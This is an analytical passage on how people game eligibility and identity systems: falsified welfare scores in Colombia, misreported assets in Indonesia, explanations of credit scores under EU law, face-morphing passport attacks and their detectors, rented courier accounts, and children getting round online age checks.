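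*Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) examined the records of about 18 million people in urban areas, collected between 1994 and 2003. In the early years, the distribution of scores had no clear jump at the cutoff of 47. Some time after July 1997, the government explained the formula to municipal administrators in a presentation, which it also distributed as a pamphlet. In 1998 a jump appeared exactly at the cutoff, with far more people just below it than just above it, and the jump grew over the following years.

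To compare municipalities, Camacho and Conover measured this bunching as follows:

jump = (share of interviews within 3 points below the cutoff − share within 3 points above it) / 3

If 12% of a town's interviews fell just below the cutoff and 6% just above it, the jump would be 0.02. They repeated the calculation with 5 points on each side. A poor town can have a positive jump without cheating because more of its families have low scores, so their main test compares each town with itself in different election years.

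A jump could have innocent causes, and Camacho and Conover checked several. The questionnaire allows about 16 billion combinations of answers, so the formula might have produced more scores just below 47 than just above it. They counted the combinations behind each score and found no such break. Colombia also had a recession in 1999, which could have made more families poor. But when they applied the formula to national household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which nobody had a reason to cheat, the distribution of scores was smooth at 47. They also did not find that interviewers had moved to poorer places over time. Such a move could have lowered scores in general but would not have produced a sharp break at one number.

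### Why officials cheated

The pamphlet went to officials, not to the families they scored. Camacho and Conover mention stories of families cheating by hiding their possessions or borrowing other people's children for the interview. But the records contain patterns that families could hardly have produced on their own.

The researchers recalculated the scores from the recorded answers. The results mostly matched the recorded scores and had the same jump at 47, so whoever cheated had usually falsified the answers and let the program calculate the score. The researchers then looked for families in the same municipality and month with identical scores on all four parts of the index, and found about 415,000 people with suspiciously similar answers. Of these, 97% scored below 47, compared with about half of the people in the 1993 national survey, and 91% were interviewed after 1997.

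One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day. They lived in different neighbourhoods, but their records all showed the same schooling, earnings and possessions, the same supervisor and data-entry clerk, and a score of 31. A count of scores just below 47 would miss all of them. Unlike the bad borrowers in the worked game, a clerk who invents a whole questionnaire needs no more effort to produce a 31 than a 46, so looking for bunching is better at revealing careful cheating than careless cheating like this.

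Camacho and Conover explain the officials' behaviour with a model of a mayor who wants votes. The mayor lowers the scores of a share p of the people above the cutoff:

p = ψφRb(1 − F(s₀)) / c

R is what winning the election is worth to the politician, b is what a place in the programme is worth to a voter, and 1 − F(s₀) is the share of people above the cutoff s₀. ψ and φ describe how easily votes swing, and ψ is larger when the race is closer. The cost of cheating, including the risk of exposure, rises with c. The answer is a benefit divided by a cost, as in the formula for faking texts in Kenya. In this model, giving officials the formula lowered c.

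Before 1998, mayors had an easier way to win votes. They could hold more interviews before an election, because many people believed that an interview was enough to qualify. The number of interviews rose sharply before the 1997 vote. In the 2011 version of their paper, Camacho and Conover describe this earlier behaviour as strategic and the later changes to scores as corrupt.

Election results support the model. Where the previous mayoral race was about 18 percentage points closer, the jump in the six months before the next election was 0.18 standard deviations larger. At other times, the closeness of the race made no detectable difference. Colombian mayors could not serve consecutive terms, but they could help their party's candidate or run for another office later. Jumps were also slightly smaller in places with more community organisations or newspaper readers. Camacho and Conover treat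 this as suggestive, because such places may differ in other ways.

The evidence that officials cheated is strong, but the effect of releasing the formula is harder to measure. Every municipality could learn the formula at about the same time, so there is no comparison group without access to it. Voters were also learning in those years that they needed a low score as well as an interview, which gave mayors a new reason to lower scores even if they only half understood the formula.

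### What the false scores cost

Camacho and Conover roughly estimate that three million of Colombia's about 40 million people had their scores changed between 1994 and 2003. That was equal to about a third of the number who should have qualified, and it cost about 7% of the health and social security budget.

How much of this money was wasted depends on who received it. In the 1993 survey, people at the cutoff had a family income of about $49 per person a month, after adjusting for prices, compared with $36 for people scoring 25 or less and $682 for those scoring 75 or more. A family whose score was lowered from 49 to 46 was therefore still very poor. Camacho and Conover accept that the cheating could have done some good if it helped people in need, but they think it was more likely wasteful if politicians chose families for their connections.

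The false scores also made the insurance harder to evaluate. Researchers would normally compare people just below the cutoff with people just above it, because the two groups should be nearly identical except for the insurance. That comparison fails if officials choose who falls below the cutoff. A model trained on the same records would also learn from the invented families.

Colombia started a second census in 2003 with a new questionnaire and a secret formula. The government also restricted interviews and the award of benefits before elections in some municipalities. Some individuals still cheated in the second census, according to a 2008 study by Martha Bottia and colleagues that Camacho and Conover cite.

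### A secret formula with visible questions

People who do not know a scoring formula can still guess what matters from the questions they are asked. Indonesia has never published the formula it uses to choose households for anti-poverty programmes, but officials ask the questions in every household they visit. *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests* (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2020) reports a study, carried out with the government, of how people responded to the questions.

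In 2015 officials interviewed 25 million households for a new census of the poor. The researchers randomly divided the country's 34 provinces into groups. In some provinces officials asked whether the household owned a flat-screen television, and in the others they asked how many rooms the house had. The researchers also chose at random between a question about mobile-phone SIM cards and one about toilets. The government did not use any of the four answers to select beneficiaries, but households could not have known this.

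About six months later, the national statistics agency ran a survey unrelated to benefits. In provinces where the census had asked about televisions, households were 1.7 percentage points less likely to report owning a flat screen. About 11% of households reported owning one, so this was a relative fall of about 15%. The other three questions had no detectable effect.

Households could have bought fewer televisions or hidden the ones they had. Banerjee and colleagues checked retailers' sales figures and found no fall. To explain the survey answers, sales would have had to drop by 61% in the provinces where the census had asked about televisions. The researchers estimate that at least 96% of the change was in what people reported. By March 2017 the difference in reported ownership had disappeared.

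The households seem to have guessed well. Banerjee and colleagues estimated how much a household could have gained by lying if the formula had included the new questions. Hiding a television would have raised many owners' chances of qualifying by about 12 percentage points, more than lying about any of the other three items. A television is also easier to hide than a room or a toilet.

The response was milder than in Colombia. Secrecy and complexity may have limited it, since the census asked about 34 housing characteristics and assets. People respond more drastically to simple rules. When England and Scotland taxed houses by their number of windows in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, owners boarded windows up. But the experiment did not compare a secret formula with a published one, so it cannot show how much of the difference was due to secrecy. It shows that people may give misleading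 answers to a survey that has no bearing on their benefits, which could distort the government's poverty statistics.

### The right to an explanation

In Europe, an operator may have to explain its score even if it would prefer secrecy. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Article 22 allows them in some cases, such as when a contract requires one or the person has consented. The person can then usually demand human intervention, give her own view and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

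In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union decided what this phrase requires. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet indicated that she could not afford it. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment, and the firm replied that its method was a trade secret.

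An Austrian court had already ruled against the firm in 2019, but the city of Vienna refused to enforce the judgment because it thought the firm had explained enough. The firm had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and had given her a score that indicated very good credit. The Viennese court hearing her case saw clear signs that this information was wrong, since the actual assessment had led the phone company to turn her down. Nobody had yet established how the error arose, and CK could not find out without access to the calculation.

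The Court of Justice held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the firm had actually applied to her data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far the result would have changed if her data had been different.

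A trade secret does not automatically override this right. An operator that claims one must disclose the protected information to the competent court or data protection authority, according to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects about automated* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox. The authority or court then weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally excluded access whenever it would reveal a business secret, because these decisions must be made case by case.

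The ruling does not require lenders to publish their formulas. But an explanation of what would have changed the decision could be more useful than the formula to someone gaming the system. If a lender tells an applicant that she would have qualified with one fewer credit card, she knows what to change. People could also compare their explanations to reconstruct the rule, much as the fraudster with the 30 SIM cards did from a lender's approvals.

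### Germany's published score

Germany's largest credit bureau, SCHUFA, has gone much further than the Court requires. It holds data on about 68 million people, according to vzbv (2026), the federation of German consumer organisations. In 2022 it described the factors in its score but kept the exact formula secret, officially to prevent manipulation, as Basic Thinking's *Score-Simulator* (2022) reported. The following year it lost its own case before the Court of Justice. Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg, a consumer advice centre, explains that under the ruling a SCHUFA score counts as an automated decision if it largely determines whether a person gets a contract.

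In March 2026 SCHUFA introduced a score that people can calculate themselves. It runs from 100 to 999 and, according to SCHUFA, is the sum of points for twelve criteria. The bureau previously used 250 criteria, according to IamExpat's *What are the new changes to Germany’s SCHUFA credit score system?* Consumers and companies now see the same number. BIIA, a trade association for the industry, reports that the basic score SCHUFA used to give consumers was not the one it showed businesses. Borrowers could therefore have spent years trying to improve a number that lenders did not use.

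Some of the published criteria would be slow to game. According to SCHUFA, a person can get up to 81 points for the age of her oldest credit card, with the maximum at 15 years, and up to 69 for the age of her oldest bank contract, with the maximum at 20 years. Credit cards count as bank contracts, so one card kept for 20 years could earn all 150 points, about a sixth of the range between the lowest and highest scores. A borrower who learns this may keep an old card she would otherwise have cancelled. Her record would still be accurate, but keeping the card would not make her any better at repaying.

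Nobody can obtain a twenty-year-old card quickly, so manipulation here mostly takes time, and honest people have to wait too. SCHUFA says that a person's age is not a criterion, according to Biallo (2026), a consumer finance guide. But German banks rarely give credit to minors, so few people under 38 can have the maximum for both criteria. A recent immigrant may be at the same disadvantage at 50. Payment defaults, which Biallo describes as the most important of the twelve criteria, are closer to what a lender wants to know, and a borrower who avoids them by paying her bills on time is doing what the lender hoped she would.

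There seems to be no evidence yet that people have gamed the new score, but it is too early to conclude much. The published score is only about seven months old, and loans made since then have had little time to go bad. Gaming may also be hard to detect. Colombia published a cutoff as well as a formula, so false scores clustered near the cutoff. SCHUFA publishes the points, but lenders combine the score with other information and set their own cutoffs. A better test would be whether the age of a person's oldest card becomes a weaker predictor of repayment over the next few years, which SCHUFA and the lenders have the data to check.

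Complaints have appeared sooner. vzbv describes people whose rating fell from "very good" or "excellent" to "good" or lower, although their finances and payment habits had not changed. One found the downgrade neither transparent nor justified. Such complaints do not show how common the problem is, and a new scale will move some people down even if it predicts better than the old one. But they point to a limit of publishing the formula, which lets a person check that SCHUFA added up her points correctly but does not explain why an old credit card should earn 81 of them.

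### Are strategic applicants attackers under the AI Act?

The European Union's AI Act classes AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, along with those that public authorities use to decide who receives essential benefits. Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to withstand "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance" by exploiting their weaknesses. It lists attacks that security measures should address where appropriate, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model make mistakes.

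The borrower who keeps an old card open to raise her credit score probably falls outside this rule. She is hardly unauthorised, since the lender invited her to apply. She is probably not a third party either. The AI Act does not define the term, but the GDPR's definition excludes the person whose data an operator processes. Her inputs are true, and the system scores them as its designers intended. A lawyer could argue that a feature anyone can exploit is a weakness, and that she keeps the card only to change the output. But this reading would also cover someone who pays off a debt to improve her score.

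Article 15(5) is harder to apply to an applicant who forges a payslip. She has designed an input to cause a mistake, which is one of the listed attacks, but she is also the person the system scores. A Colombian clerk who entered false answers would fit the wording no better, because he was authorised to use the system, though perhaps not in that way. The article therefore applies more easily to an outside hacker than to the people who have done the most damage to scores in practice.

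Despite this gap, operators must still deal with strategic applicants, because Article 15 also requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust throughout their lifecycle, regardless of who causes a failure. Developers of systems that keep learning in use must also limit feedback loops in which biased outputs affect later inputs. A lender whose score became less reliable as borrowers adapted to it could fall short of these requirements even if nobody had attacked the system.

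These duties do not apply yet. A law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and public benefits, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so a hand-made points formula could be exempt even if a learned model for the same purpose would not be.

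### Secrecy or disclosure

The case for secrecy is strongest when a feature is as easy to fake as texting. While the rule stays secret, honest borrowers avoid the social burden of having to match people who fake it.

A secret scoring rule, however, rarely stays hidden from everyone. In Colombia, officials had the formula while many families were still unsure what made them eligible, so the people who could benefit most from cheating knew more than those who might have complained. A loan broker who sees hundreds of decisions can work out a lot about a secret score and sell what he learns. Applicants who cannot afford his advice have to guess, and in Kenya people who guessed often changed their behaviour in the wrong direction. Secrecy can therefore give richer applicants, who already find it easier to manipulate their scores, an advantage in knowledge as well.

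Publishing the rule reduces the value of inside knowledge but does not remove the market for advice. Fiedler (2026), in the trade article *Neuer SCHUFA-Score*, points out that the new score gives financial intermediaries opportunities to advise clients. SCHUFA's website directs people to a partner's service that offers tips for a better rating. Free tips help people who could not have paid a broker, but following the tips can still take money or years of waiting.

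Keeping a scoring rule secret also makes its mistakes harder to find. CK could not find out why a firm that gave her a very good score had also judged her unable to pay €10 a month. In Colombia, access to the formula helped people commit the fraud, but it also helped Camacho and Conover expose it. They could recalculate millions of scores from the recorded answers, and in four municipalities they found whole-number scores that the formula could not have produced. Without the formula, they could still have seen the jump at 47, but they could not have made those checks.

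An operator could disclose its rule only to a court or regulator, which would keep the rule from most people who want to game it. But the court or regulator would need the skill to find errors. The Viennese court had to appoint an expert to say what Dun & Bradstreet should disclose. Noticing a pattern like Colombia's would also require examining many scores, and a court usually sees one person's case.

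The risk of publishing a scoring rule depends largely on who supplies the data. SCHUFA takes fairly little risk by publishing how many points an old credit card earns, because banks report the card's age and borrowers cannot backdate it. Colombia let municipalities enter the survey answers while their mayors were competing for votes, and the new secret formula did not change the incentive to falsify those answers. For an index like Colombia's, independent checks on a random sample of interviews would probably protect the score better than secrecy, and they would still work if the formula leaked.

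## Identity checks in which the genuine holder takes part in the deception

Many countries have let passport applicants supply their own photographs, so the applicant controls the data that later identity checks depend on, much as Colombia's municipalities controlled the survey answers. Unlike a loan applicant who alters her data to get a better decision about herself, a passport applicant may be entitled to her passport but can submit a photograph that lets someone else travel on it too.

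### How a computer compares two faces

At an automated border gate, a camera photographs the traveller and software compares the result with the picture in the passport. This is *face verification*, which asks whether two images show the same person. (Picking one face out of a crowd is a different task.) A neural network turns each image into a vector, a list of numbers that can be thought of as an arrow. Arrows for the same person should point in similar directions, so a common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

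similarity = cos(angle between a and b); a match if similarity ≥ t

The score is 1 when the directions are identical and 0 when they are at right angles. The operator chooses the threshold t. In *FATE MORPH*, its ongoing test of face software, NIST sets t so that one in 10,000 pairs of different people wrongly matches. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* (Ngan and Grother, 2025), NIST's latest guidance, explains that a stricter threshold would refuse more honest travellers because ageing, injuries and poor photographs lower the score.

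Some people who try to defeat identity checks want the software to take them for someone else. Biometric Update's *CBP face biometrics catch two imposters at airports in Canada* describes one such impostor, a woman in Toronto who tried to enter the United States on her sister's passport. Others want the software not to recognise them, such as someone who was deported under one name and returns under another. A stricter matching threshold makes it harder for impostors to pass but easier for the others to avoid recognition.

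Software can also mistake an innocent person for someone in hiding. Canadian officials ordered Farhan Mahmood, a restaurant worker, to leave the country after software matched his driving-licence photograph to a man with no right to be in Canada. Mahmood says he is a different man who looks similar, according to Biometric Update's *Canada Border Services Agency's use of facial recognition flags man*.

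The remaining adversary is a genuine holder who helps another person pass. They blend their faces into one photograph, a technique called *morphing*, and the holder uses the photograph to apply for a passport in her own name. The state issues a genuine document that both can use. The University of Reading's *The Morphing Attack* points out that if officials catch the other traveller, the holder can plausibly deny having known about the deception.

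### Why one photograph matches two people

Suppose two people's arrows are 70 degrees apart. Their similarity is 0.34, so with a threshold of 0.5 neither can use the other's passport. If the arrow for a blend of their photographs (a morph) fell exactly halfway between them, it would be 35 degrees from each, and both people would match it at 0.82. Real morphs don't fall so exactly in the middle, but Ngan and Grother also expect a morph to score somewhere between a true match and a mismatch. A threshold of 0.85 would stop this morph, but it would also reject any honest traveller whose ten-year-old photograph scores 0.8. Morphs work best when the two people share a sex and are similar in age and race, partly because an official may also look at the picture.

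Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* reports results, presented by Mei Ngan in May 2026, showing that leading developers' face recognition software had become much better at recognising the right person over seven years, but that its vulnerability to morphs had fallen little, if at all. *Morphing Attack Detection* (Busch, 2022) goes further and says that accurate systems are more vulnerable. This makes sense, since software that can recognise a woman despite ten years of ageing can probably also recognise her in a picture that is half somebody else.

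People also do poorly at spotting morphs. In a study described in Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope*, untrained observers accepted just over two thirds of half-and-half morphs as pictures of the fraudster. Telling them about morphs improved the result by only 10%.

### From a demonstration to a business

*The Magic Passport* (Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni, 2014) introduced the problem with a story about a wanted criminal who wants to fly abroad but can't use his own passport, so he calls a good friend. The researchers' group at the University of Bologna says it was the first to demonstrate that automatic face recognition is very sensitive to morphs. But according to Biometric Update, the German Federal Police had already found a morphed photograph in 2013, in a British passport that a traveller presented.

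In 2018 a member of the German activist group Peng! applied for a passport in Berlin with a picture that was half her and half Federica Mogherini, then the European Union's foreign policy chief. She received a genuine passport, and she told Vice that officials never mentioned fraud. Peng! was protesting against European migration policy. The group also put up a photo booth in Hamburg where visitors could blend their passport pictures with another person's, according to Machine Vision UiB.

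By then other people were probably selling the same thing. Slovenian police reported in September 2021 that they had found more than 40 cases at Ljubljana airport in twelve months. Busch describes a professional service that supplied Albanians with Slovenian passports and a route to Canada through Vienna and Warsaw. The Albanians presumably wanted these passports because Slovenians, unlike Albanians, can visit Canada without a visa.

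Nobody knows how common morphs are. Science Norway's *Manipulated photos enable two people to use the same passport* puts the number found at European borders at over 1,000. But when the European research project iMARS asked 20 agencies, about half had never found one and the rest had found between one and five each, according to Biometric Update. That is about 50 at most, hardly more than a single airport found in one year. Busch told a Bundestag hearing that the known cases were found by chance, because the travellers had behaved wrongly in some way (*Wortprotokoll der 103. Sitzung*, 2020). The counts therefore reflect each agency's effort and luck more than the number of morphs in use.

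### What the detectors catch

A passport office often has only the picture the applicant submitted. A single-photo detector searches that picture for traces of blending, such as inconsistent skin texture. A two-photo detector checks the passport photograph against a trustworthy picture of one of the two people, such as one just taken at a border gate.

In 2020 most single-photo detectors were close to useless. Ngan, Grother and colleagues (2020) found in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* that they generally missed over 88% of morphs when the researchers allowed one false alarm per 100 unmorphed photographs. A detector from Bologna was the exception, missing only 5% of the morphs that the researchers made with Bologna's own technique.

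That exception was typical of later progress. In August 2025, NIST reported that the best single-photo detectors could catch up to 100% of morphs at the same false-alarm rate if they had trained on morphs made with the same software. On morphs from unfamiliar software, the figure could fall to well below 40%. Credit models trained against a single kind of attack had the same weakness, but it matters more here because the applicant chooses the software. The best two-photo detectors were more consistent, catching between 72% and 90% of morphs whatever the software. In May 2026, Ngan gave the example of a leading two-photo detector that would catch about 72% of morphs at one false alarm in 100.

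### Most alarms are about honest people

One false alarm in 100 sounds tolerable, but it applies to all the honest applicants, and there are a great many of them. The Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Sicherheit* (2020), the bill behind Germany's new photograph rules, expected about 57 million passports and identity cards over five years, or 11.4 million a year. Suppose that 1,000 of the 11.4 million contain a morph, a number chosen only for illustration. Let p be the share of morphs among all applications, d the share of morphs that the detector catches and f the share of honest photographs that it flags. Then:

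share of alarms that are real = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

With d at 72% and f at 1%, the answer is about 0.6%. The table compares this detector with two imaginary improvements.

| Detector | Morphs caught | Honest applicants flagged | Alarms for each real morph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 72%, flags 1 honest photo in 100 | 720 | 113,990 | 159 |
| Catches all morphs, flags 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 113,990 | 115 |
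| Catches 72%, flags 1 in 10,000 | 720 | 1,140 | 2.6 |

Reducing false alarms would make an alarm much more credible, but catching every morph would hardly help. Ngan and colleagues made the related point in 2020 that even a detector that missed most morphs would be useful if it never raised a false alarm.

Germany has about 6,115 offices that issue these documents. With the detector in the first row, the average office would get an alarm roughly every three weeks, but a real morph would cause one only about once every eight and a half years. Most clerks would go years without seeing a true alarm, and I expect many would stop taking alarms seriously. About 114,000 honest people a year might have to come back for another photograph.

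Ngan and Grother advise a passport office to set the detector's threshold so that it raises no more alarms each day than staff can investigate, and to accept that it will miss more morphs. They describe a harder choice at border gates, where the detector's false alarms add to the face matcher's. An airport could keep the queue moving by making the matcher less strict, but this would let more ordinary impostors through.

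### Who takes the photograph

Even with a detector in place, applicants can submit any picture they like. Since 1 May 2025, Germany has instead required them to have their picture taken at the issuing office or by a photographer, who uploads it to a secure cloud. According to the Federal Ministry of the Interior, the photographer gives the applicant a printed code, which the office uses to find the file. The German government's *Effectively preventing manipulation* gives morphing as the reason for the change.

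In threat-model terms, the new rule removes a capability. The applicant may have the same goal and know as much about morphing as before, but she no longer handles the image. She and a willing friend used to need only free software. Now they also need a dishonest photographer or official, a way into the cloud, or a camera that can be fooled. A better detector would still let them try morphing software that it was not trained on.

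The rule also avoids the base-rate problem, because it applies equally to every applicant and involves no accusation. Everyone bears a small cost instead, such as the 6 euros that heise online's *Digital photos only* gives as the price of a picture at the office. Honest applicants may benefit too, since better pictures should mean fewer wrongful refusals at the border. According to the bill, up to 60% of the photographs submitted in some municipalities had failed the technical requirements for face recognition.

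How much security the rule adds depends on the photographers. At the hearing, the consultant Roland Appel said that nobody could rule out manipulation in studios or in the cloud, and that taking every picture at the office would be safest. The government had rejected this because of the economic effect on photo shops. Appel was also arguing against a state monopoly on office cameras, but his point about studios is still valid. Ngan and Grother recommend training and vetting photographers, and they trust an unattended booth only if it can distinguish a live face from a picture on a screen.

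Morph detectors are still useful at borders. German passports can be valid for ten years, so one issued with a morphed photo in April 2025 could remain in use until 2035. Germany's rule also doesn't affect passports from countries that still accept applicants' own pictures. Ngan and Grother suggest that gates could skip morph detection for passports from countries that photograph applicants under supervision, which would spare those travellers false alarms.

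For suspicious cases, Busch also recommended comparing the traveller's fingerprints with those stored on the chip in European passports. Officials normally take the stored prints from the applicant in person, so they should match only the holder, even though a blended face may match two travellers. In 2020 this comparison was not a standard part of border control.

### Couriers who rent out their accounts

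Food-delivery platforms have a similar problem without any altered pictures. A courier with the right to work opens an account, passes the platform's checks and rents his login to someone who couldn't pass them, such as a migrant without a work permit. That person then makes deliveries under the courier's real name and photograph.

Platforms such as Uber Eats and Deliveroo responded to account rental with face checks, in which the courier takes a selfie and software compares it with the account photograph. This works against a renter acting alone, because his face doesn't match the photograph. But the account holder earns money from the rental and may be willing to take the selfie himself. The software then correctly reports a match, so making it more accurate would not solve the problem.

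Supervised photography, which is so effective against morphed passport photographs, would not help here because the account photograph is already genuine. Security depends instead on how often the platform checks. Two people with a morphed passport have to deceive the state only once, when the holder applies, and the holder can then stay at home, whereas a courier who rents out his account has to be available for every selfie. Frequent checks at unpredictable times therefore demand more of the courier, and could make renting out an account more trouble than it is worth.

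Repeated checks also produce more wrongful refusals. If the software wrongly refused an honest courier once in 200 checks, a courier checked once a day for 250 working days would be refused a little more than once a year on average. A traveller refused at a gate can usually walk over to an officer, but a courier may lose a shift, or his account, before anyone looks at the pictures.

Couriers are sometimes allowed to work on someone else's account. Deliveroo's British contracts, for example, have let couriers send a substitute. A platform that registers substitutes can check the face and the right to work of the person making the delivery. Lawful substitutes can then work openly, but a migrant without a work permit still has to rent an account from someone willing to take the face checks.

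## Age checks on social media

When a social network checks a user's age, it judges whether she is old enough from a selfie, the birthday she gives or how she behaves online. It usually has no photograph on file to compare her with, unlike a delivery platform checking whether a courier has rented out his account. The children the network is trying to find have the most reason to mislead it.

Those children risk little by trying. Australia requires social media platforms to keep under-16s from holding accounts, but only the companies face penalties, not children or parents, according to *Early days, early insights* (2026), a report by eSafety, the country's online safety regulator. The platforms' interests are also mixed. A lender loses money when it accepts a bad borrower, but a platform that mistakes a 14-year-old for an adult keeps a user, and suffers only if a regulator or the public objects.

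### Estimating an age from a face

Face verification needs two pictures, but *facial age estimation* needs only one. Developers train a neural network on photographs of people whose ages they know, correcting it until its guesses come close, and it can then give an age for a new face without knowing whose face it is. The usual measure of accuracy is:

average error = average of |estimated age − true age|

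The best age-estimation program in a 2014 NIST study was wrong by 4.3 years on average. By October 2024 the leader's error was about 2.7 years on two kinds of official photograph, according to Biometric Update's *Age estimation leaders emerge in NIST evaluation*, though the 2014 and 2024 tests may not have used comparable pictures. NIST averaged the later figure over both sexes and 13 ages, so it is a poor guide to the error for 15-year-olds. Biometric Update's *Latest NIST age estimation test shows gains by Cognitec, Idemia, Innovatrics, Yoti* reported that the August 2025 results included a separate figure for ages 13 to 16, on which the supplier Yoti did best.

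Accuracy also varies with sex and region of origin. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that in May 2026 the supplier Innovatrics had low errors for men from East Asia, South East Asia and Eastern Europe, and had reduced its error for East African men and women to below 3.5 years.

These tests don't include adversaries. The photographs come from sources such as applications, border crossings and arrests, and the people in them were not trying to pass as old enough to use TikTok.

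### A pass mark above the legal age

Suppose the legal age is 16, and the software's errors follow a bell curve around the true age with a standard deviation of 3 years. The average error is then about 2.4 years. The platform accepts anyone whose estimate reaches a pass mark t and asks everyone else for documents. For a person whose true age is a:

chance of passing = 1 − Φ((t − a) / 3)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. The table shows the formula's results for 100 people of each age, all on their birthdays.

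| Pass mark | 15-year-olds accepted | 17-year-olds asked for documents | 20-year-olds asked for documents | 25-year-olds asked for documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 37 | 37 | 9 | 0 |
| 18 | 16 | 63 | 25 | 1 |
| 20 | 5 | 84 | 50 | 5 |

A platform that sets the pass mark at the legal age lets in more than a third of the 15-year-olds. Raising it to 20 stops most of them, but half of the 20-year-olds then have to find a document to get an account they are entitled to. This extra step is part of the social burden, the effort and expense it takes for qualified people to be recognised as qualified.

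A less accurate estimate makes both errors more common. If the average error for some group were 3.2 years, a pass mark of 18 would let in 23 of its 15-year-olds instead of 16, and would ask 31 of its 20-year-olds for documents instead of 25.

British shops use a similar margin when they sell alcohol. Under a policy called Challenge 25, they ask anyone who looks younger than 25 to prove that they are at least 18. NIST tests software with the same threshold, and Biometric Update reports that the best program in May 2026 mistook about one under-age person in 60 for someone 25 or over, a false positive rate of 1.7%, give or take a percentage point. The same seven-year margin above 16 would set the threshold at 23, and most users aged 16 to 22 would be asked for documents, which the youngest are least likely to have.

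A child needs to pass only once, so repeated attempts weaken any margin. eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a report on platforms' compliance, found that some allowed ten or more tries at the same check, although the recommended maximum is five. With a pass mark of 18, a single try lets in 16 of the hundred 15-year-olds. If the tries were independent, five would let in 58 and ten would let in 82. The real figures would be lower, because software that classifies a face correctly once will probably do so again.

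### Britain after July 2025

Britain's Online Safety Act requires services that allow pornography, or harmful content about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, to use "highly effective" age checks to keep under-18s away from it. This duty began in July 2025 for sites where users post the content. Asking for a date of birth is not enough. The Act did not set a minimum age for holding an account.

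Ofcom, the British communications regulator, reported over 69 million age checks at 32 services between July and December 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months (*Report on the use of age assurance*, 2026). The ten most popular pornography sites in Britain now all check ages. The share of children who had encountered a highly effective check rose from 25% in July 2025 to 43% in January 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Social media companies have failed to enforce their minimum age requirements*.

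A child can get a false result from an age check, for example by entering an invented birthday or using someone else's document. She can also avoid taking the check by using a site that doesn't have one, browsing without an account or appearing to be in another country.

Avoiding age checks seems to be very common. BMG Research's *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026), which the British government commissioned, reports a May 2026 survey of 2,299 children aged 11 to 17. Of these, 53% had deliberately chosen a website, app or game because it had no age check or one that looked easy to get round. Ofcom also found that almost half of the pornography services that children visited had no age checks, and that some of these became more popular while many sites that had introduced checks lost much of their traffic.

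In the BMG survey, 39% of children said they had got round a check at least once. Only 5% told Ofcom they had bypassed one, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks across platforms*. Much of the gap probably comes from what the surveys counted. BMG included tick boxes and birthday forms, which account for most of the circumvention it found, and it left out children aged 8 to 10, whom Ofcom included. Ofcom also accepts that some children may not admit to bypassing checks.

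Fewer children had got past a stronger check. Among those who had posed as someone old enough, 11% had used a parent's or relative's identity document and 6% had used altered images or a disguise. Half of the children who had got past any kind of check had learned how from friends their own age, and 10% had learned from a parent or guardian.

Public debate has focused on virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country. Daily users of VPN apps in Britain doubled to around 1.5 million after the duties began, then fell to 900,000 by November. Nobody established how many of the new users were children. In the BMG survey, 22% of children had used a VPN in the previous three months. The most common reason was privacy, and only about a fifth of those who had ever used one said one reason was to reach age-restricted sites, apps or games. A parent paid for the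 service in 43% of cases. Counting VPN users would therefore greatly overstate how many children are evading age checks.

Ofcom found no significant change in the share of children who encountered harmful content in the first nine months of the checks, Nation.Cymru's *Online safety laws has so far not helped protect children in UK* reported. The checks could still be working at pornography sites, since many children come across such material elsewhere without looking for it. Of the children in the BMG survey who had recently seen explicit sexual content, 40% had been scrolling when they came across it and 25% had been searching for it.

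### Australia after December 2025

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required social media platforms to take "reasonable steps" to prevent under-16s from having accounts. eSafety considers that the rule applies to ten large platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. By mid-December the platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, and by March 2026 they had blocked more than 300,000 others.

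These figures count accounts rather than children, and eSafety points out that one child may have several accounts, some of them long abandoned. If a single login opens several services, a company may also report blocking a child from a service she never tried to use.

Surveys show a much smaller change. eSafety questioned the same 803 children, aged 10 to 15, shortly before or around when the rule took effect and again about three months later. The share with an account on at least one restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, and the share who had used one in the previous four weeks fell from 85.9% to 81.5%. An independent study of 408 adolescents in the British Medical Journal found that 85% of those aged 12 to 15 were still using social media after three months, according to Reuters' *Australia toughens kids' social media ban* (2026).

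In eSafety's sample, 13% of the children had an account before the rule and none afterwards. Most of these children, 10% of the whole sample, were still using a restricted platform without an account of their own, which the rule does not forbid.

eSafety asked the children who still had accounts how they had kept them. They could give more than one reason.

| Reason | Share of children who still had an account |
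|---|---|
| The platform had not yet asked for proof of age | 50.2% |
| The account gave an age of 16 or over | 37.1% |
| The platform's check got the child's age wrong | 18.2% |
| Another way round the check, such as a disguise or someone else's document | 12.0% |
| Help from a parent | 10.9% |
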